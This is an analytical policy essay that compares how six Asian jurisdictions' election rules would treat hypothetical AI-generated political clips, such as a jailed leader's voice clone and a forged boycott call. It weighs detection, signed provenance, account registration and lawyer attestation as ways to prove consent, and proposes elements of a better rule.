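Suppose each clip appears on a public website ten days before a vote, Japan's law is already in force, and Pakistan has adopted its draft unchanged. India's October 2025 advisory covers every general election and by-election until further orders, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025).

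The verdicts below are readings of the rules and officials' explanations, and a court might disagree. "With label" means the clip is lawful only if it is labelled. A question mark means the wording leaves real doubt.

| Clip | South Korea | Singapore | India | Japan | Taiwan | Pakistan (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed leader's captioned clone | Barred | Barred | With label | With label | Allowed | With label |
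| Forged boycott call by the same leader | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Poor candidate dubbed into another language | Barred | Barred? | With label | With label | Allowed | With label |
| Dead founder's endorsement | Barred | Allowed | With label? | With label | Allowed? | Barred? |
| Parody in the president's voice | Allowed? | Allowed | With label? | Allowed | Allowed? | Barred |
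| Candidate who cannot speak | Barred | Barred | With label | With label | Allowed | With label |
| Supporter's flattering video | Barred | Barred | With label | With label | Allowed unless she objects | Barred? |

South Korea would bar six of the seven clips, Singapore five and Pakistan four. India, Japan and Taiwan would bar only the forgery.

### The jailed leader and his forger

South Korea and Singapore treat the leader's captioned clone and the forged boycott call alike. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo told an MP that a label would not automatically exempt a clip, because some people miss labels and others remove them before sharing it (Teo, 2024, *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*).

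The result changes if the leader is not on the ballot, as with Imran Khan in 2024. Singapore's ban protects only candidates, so it would cover neither the clone nor the forgery, though officials could still act against the forgery under the general law on online falsehoods. In Taiwan the leader could not use the removal procedure, but the forger would still risk prison for spreading a falsehood to make the party's candidates lose. A rule that protects only candidates therefore gives the least help to a politician the state has kept from standing.

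The other four rules separate the clone from the forgery, provided that somebody can tell which is which.

### The doubtful verdicts

Even if everyone in the audience knew that the founder was dead, that would not help the party in South Korea, because the election commission's casebook tells officials to ignore background knowledge when they judge whether a clip looks real. Singapore's ban doesn't apply because the founder is not a candidate. MPs asked why the ban also leaves out faked endorsements by influencers and entertainers, and Teo replied that somebody would have to decide how influential a person must be to count.

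India forbids parties to misrepresent a person without consent in a way likely to mislead voters, according to Deccan Herald. The founder cannot consent, but a labelled avatar of a man everyone knows is dead probably misleads few people. Pakistan's draft forbids parties to misrepresent a person's words and does not limit this to the living, so a new speech by the founder's avatar probably breaks it. In Taiwan, a prosecutor might call the endorsement a falsehood spread to get somebody elected. That offence covers recordings and video, according to the Supreme Prosecutors Office, but the label would make it harder to prove.

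It is unclear whether Singapore allows dubbing, because the candidate did say the same thing in another language. The illustrations in the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) suggest a ban. One describes a clip of a candidate saying two sentences that the candidate did say, but with a long pause added between them. If adding a pause is enough to break the rule, changing the language presumably is too. The candidate could use subtitles, or have someone with a different voice read a translation over the film.

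Teo addressed almost exactly the case of the candidate who cannot speak. She said that if a person writes a speech and AI generates a video of the candidate reading it, the law prohibits the video. But the ban covers only online advertising, so the candidate could play her cloned voice through a loudspeaker at a rally. A film of the rally would then show something that really happened. The Act also lets the government exclude further circumstances by regulation, so it could exempt candidates with speech disabilities without passing a new law. South Korea's ban covers making and screening a deepfake as well as posting it, so she could not play the clone at a rally there.

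The parody is probably lawful in South Korea, because nobody could mistake a talking chemical for a real situation and the video may not be campaigning at all. The question mark is there because the voice alone could pass for the president's. In Japan a parody that nobody could take for real footage needs no label. The ministry's outline of the law also limits the labelling of material against a candidate to the period between the official election notice and polling day. Taiwan's election law would not restrict the parody, but prosecutors opened a forgery case over the actual parody. In India a party would have to label it, and a court might still order it taken down, as happened to the Congress party's video of Narendra Modi's mother.

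Singapore's rules make no exception for flattering content such as the supporter's video. *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024), a statement by the digital ministry (MDDI), defines election advertising to include anything that can reasonably be regarded as enhancing a candidate's standing. A rival may ask officials to review the video, and they would then ask the candidate whether the visit took place. If she doesn't answer, they can still act on other objective information.

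Taiwan lets the candidate decide whether to complain, which is sensible when the video misleads nobody. But she has no reason to complain if voters wrongly believe that she went to the flood. According to Geo News, Pakistan's draft applies to parties and their supporters, and bars "false" likenesses of candidates as well as derogatory ones, so it may also ban flattering fakes.

### What a detector can tell an official

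Detection software can help officials decide whether AI made a clip, but there is little evidence on how well it works in Asian elections. The main published figure is still the 92% that South Korea's interior ministry gives for its own model. According to Ahn, the model examines the overall flow of a video and looks for traces of manipulation in areas such as the face. The ministry gives one figure for video and audio together, and does not say how well the model works on voice messages or on files that many people have forwarded.

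Forwarding can make a fake harder to detect. Messaging apps and telephone networks compress audio by discarding detail that listeners hardly notice, but that detectors partly depend on. Background noise can hide more of this detail, and somebody seems to have added noise to the fake recording of Khan calling for a boycott. The Urdu recording is one of the few real tests of detection tools, which gave different estimates of how likely it was to be AI-generated.

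The best-known test in Mandarin is the recording of Ko Wen-je. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024 Election Fact-Checking Notes, Episode 1* (2023) reports that news organisations received it in mid-August 2023 and that the Investigation Bureau announced the result of its software analysis on 25 August. Listeners also had reason to doubt the recording because its sentences were disjointed and incomplete. The delay of a week or so did little harm five months before the vote, but an analysis that slow would be useless in the last days of a campaign.

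Research on detecting fake audio is no longer limited to English. In *Enhancing Deepfake Audio Detection with Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wang, Chang and Lin used Chinese and English collections of fake audio and added features that capture the emotion in a voice. But laboratory results don't give an election official in South Asia the error rate they would need for a Bengali or Hindi voice message that has passed through five phones.

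Even perfect detection software would not show whether a politician had approved a clip. Khan's party and the forger could have trained the same model on the same old speeches, and both files would then carry the same traces. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips, a perfect detector would flag 200 as AI-made, including 150 that the politicians had approved. Singapore's government has a tool called AlchemiX that compares a suspect recording with the speaker's real voice. It may expose a poor imitation, but that imitation could still be an approved clone. Khan's party had already said in its caption that the voice was AI, so officials would have learned nothing new from a detector.

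### Signed files and known accounts

Provenance data are signed information attached to a file that records who made it and with what tool. Software computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and the maker signs the fingerprint with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the file has not changed since. A forger who copies a party's logo or caption still cannot produce the party's signature without the secret key.

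The signature proves only that the holder of the key signed. A prisoner has no computer, so his party would hold the key, and the signature would show that the party approved the clip. Voters could still use it to reject forgeries by outsiders. If the party were banned, supporters who already had the public key should still be able to use it without the election body's approval. But if a company or a government office vouches for the key, it can withdraw its approval. The party should also sign in its own name, since Khan refused to identify the people who run his X account because he feared for their lives.

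Many apps strip attached information when people share a file, and a telephone call has no file to attach it to, so a missing signature proves little. Provenance data would be most useful to journalists, fact-checkers and courts that can obtain the original.

Publication on a party's registered account is simpler. Voters don't need any software, and an official can check in a minute whether a clip appeared there. In February 2024, Khan's supporters could identify the boycott call as a fake this way. But an account can stop being useful. In October 2026, his party disowned the one that had carried the genuine video. A banned party would probably lose its registration, and an election body under the government's influence could use the register as a list of accounts to block. Fulcrum notes that civil society groups in the Philippines raised concerns about registration there.

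Publication on a party's account also proves consent only for the party's own people. The day before Maharashtra voted, the BJP's official account posted recordings of its opponents that were probably AI-generated. A rule that treated anything on a registered account as authorised would have protected those recordings.

### Advance registration and a lawyer's word

In one form of advance registration, a party would submit each clip before publishing it, as campaigns in Tamil Nadu must do with advertisements on electronic and social media. That would tell officials what the party had approved. But a banned party could not register anything, and an election body that favoured the government would see the opposition's messages early and could delay them until after the vote.

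Alternatively, a politician could register the voice once, without registering each script. The registration document would say who may use the clone and who may approve the words if the politician is ill or in jail. A politician who expected to be arrested could sign it beforehand and leave copies with a lawyer and a foreign notary, so that it would survive if one of them lost a copy. The document would prove consent to the clone, but only indirectly to any particular speech. If the party also deposited a digital fingerprint of each clip with the lawyer and notary, it could later prove that the clip existed by a certain date without having shown anyone its contents beforehand.

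A signed statement from a lawyer comes closest to proving that a prisoner approved the words. The lawyer would state when the client approved the clip, and whether the client had read the whole script or supplied notes that others expanded. Singapore's system for candidates shows how to give such statements some weight. Candidates declare online whether a recording of them is genuine, because they are best placed to know, as Teo (2024) argued in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*. Officials also examine the clip. Candidates who lie can be fined or lose their seat, and can also be disqualified from standing.

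A lawyer's statement would not depend on the party's legal status, since the lawyer represents a person. But lawyers can be loyal to the party, and a government can threaten them or keep them out of the prison. In 2026 Khan's lawyer could not consult him despite a court order. If the law required a recent signature, jailers could make every new clone unlawful by refusing a visit.

The law could deal with this by presuming that a clip on the party's known account is authorised if a lawyer or a previously named representative vouches for it, unless somebody produces evidence to the contrary. If the authorities have blocked access to the prisoner, they should not be able to rely on the lack of fresh proof. A judge who doubted the statement could have the prisoner brought to court and ask him. Khan answered reporters' questions about his essay at a hearing in January 2024, so this is possible.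 A government that controls its judges could still get round these rules, whatever the method of proof.

The problem is smaller for politicians who are free to speak, because an official can ask them, as in Singapore, or wait for them to complain, as in Taiwan.

### Parts of a better rule

A legislature that wanted to protect the leader's clone and punish his forger could combine parts of the existing rules. One part would be a protected category for authorised and disclosed speech. A clip would be lawful whenever campaigning is lawful if the person shown had approved the clone and the words, and the clip disclosed both the AI and the approval. If aides had expanded a prisoner's notes, the disclosure would have to state this, as Khan's first caption partly did. For an avatar that composes its own answers, like Takahiro Anno's, the disclosure would state that software writes the replies and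 that the candidate takes responsibility for them.

South Korean officials would object that they would have to check approvals in the busiest week of a campaign, which they avoid under their ban. Governments that had jailed a rival would object that a convict was being allowed to campaign. Rumman Chowdhury's worry about "softfakes" would also remain, because an approved clip that flatters a candidate can still mislead voters. Disclosure would partly address this worry, since voters would know that a candidate's fluent Haryanvi came from a machine.

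The penalty should depend on whether a fake misleads voters about what a real person said, did or approved, whatever tool the forger used. Singapore's law already covers dubbing and splicing by hand. But its test of realism is strict, because it covers any clip that some members of the public would reasonably believe. Teo defended this on the grounds that no segment of society, however small, should vote on the basis of a false representation, and pointed to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A narrower test would cover only fakes that would leave an ordinary viewer with a false belief that could matter to a vote. Under this test, the flood visit might be unlawful, but a picture of a candidate shopping in a market probably would not be.

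Police and prosecutors would object that such a test is slower to apply, and free speech lawyers would object that officials should not judge political truth at all. People who pass on a fake in good faith should also be exempt from the penalty. Singapore gives them a defence, but they have to prove that they did not know it was fake and had no reason to suspect it. It would be fairer to make the prosecution prove that they knew.

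News reports need an exemption because journalists have to show a fake to expose it. Opposition MP He Ting Ru supported Singapore's Bill but raised concerns about its exemptions for news agencies and private messages (He, 2024, *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*). As drafted, the news exemption covers only "authorised" agencies, which may leave volunteer fact-checkers exposed.

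Fast review would have to come from a court or a body that the government does not control. In Singapore, people whose clips officials have removed can send evidence to the returning officer and then ask a court to review the decision. The Bill sets no deadline for the court, and the 2025 campaign lasted less than three weeks. A better rule would require a judge to decide within a day.

Until the judge decided, platforms could mark the clip as disputed, much like the "emergency labelling" that Nuurrianti Jalli proposes for Malaysia. Victims would object that a forgery could stay up for a day, which would be too long on polling day. The law could therefore allow immediate removal of false announcements that a candidate has withdrawn, because officials can check these against the ballot within minutes.

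Judges might object to the workload, and governments to losing control. In Pakistan's draft, the broadcasting regulator, the social media regulator and the cybercrime agency would watch for unlabelled material and report to the Election Commission. An opposition party would have good reason to prefer a judge. In Taiwan, prosecutors can issue public clarifications and notify platforms, according to Washinmura's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026). This is quick, but it means the first to say publicly what is false are prosecutors, who may later bring charges.

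An exception for satire should protect any clip that an ordinary viewer would recognise as a joke, whether or not the target agreed. Objectors would include Taiwan's ruling party, which treats unauthorised use of a voice as a wrong in itself, and fact-checkers who expect forgers to claim they were joking. The law could address the fact-checkers' concern by judging each circulated version separately, so that the exception would not cover someone who cut the opening joke from a parody and passed it on as a leak.

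In Pakistan the strongest objections would come from the institutions that satirists mock. The Election Commission of Pakistan's *Draft Code of Conduct for Political Parties, Contesting Candidates and Election Agents*, a general code that is not about AI, already has a clause against campaigns ridiculing the judiciary or the armed forces. An exception limited to AI would therefore do little for a Pakistani satirist unless the commission also changed that clause.

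The last part is a label that works in audio. A spoken notice at the start, such as "This is an AI copy of Mira Tan's voice, and she approved these words", takes about five seconds. Longer recordings would need to repeat it, because people join late and forwarded copies lose their openings. Companies that sell cloned calls would object that many people will hang up, and candidates would object that a notice will make voters trust them somewhat less, as on-screen labels did in American experiments. They may be right, though nobody seems to have tested a spoken notice on voters.

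A forger could copy the notice, but the law could make a false claim of approval an offence in itself. Tan could then say that she had never approved the recording, and an official would not have to judge how realistic it sounded or what listeners had understood.
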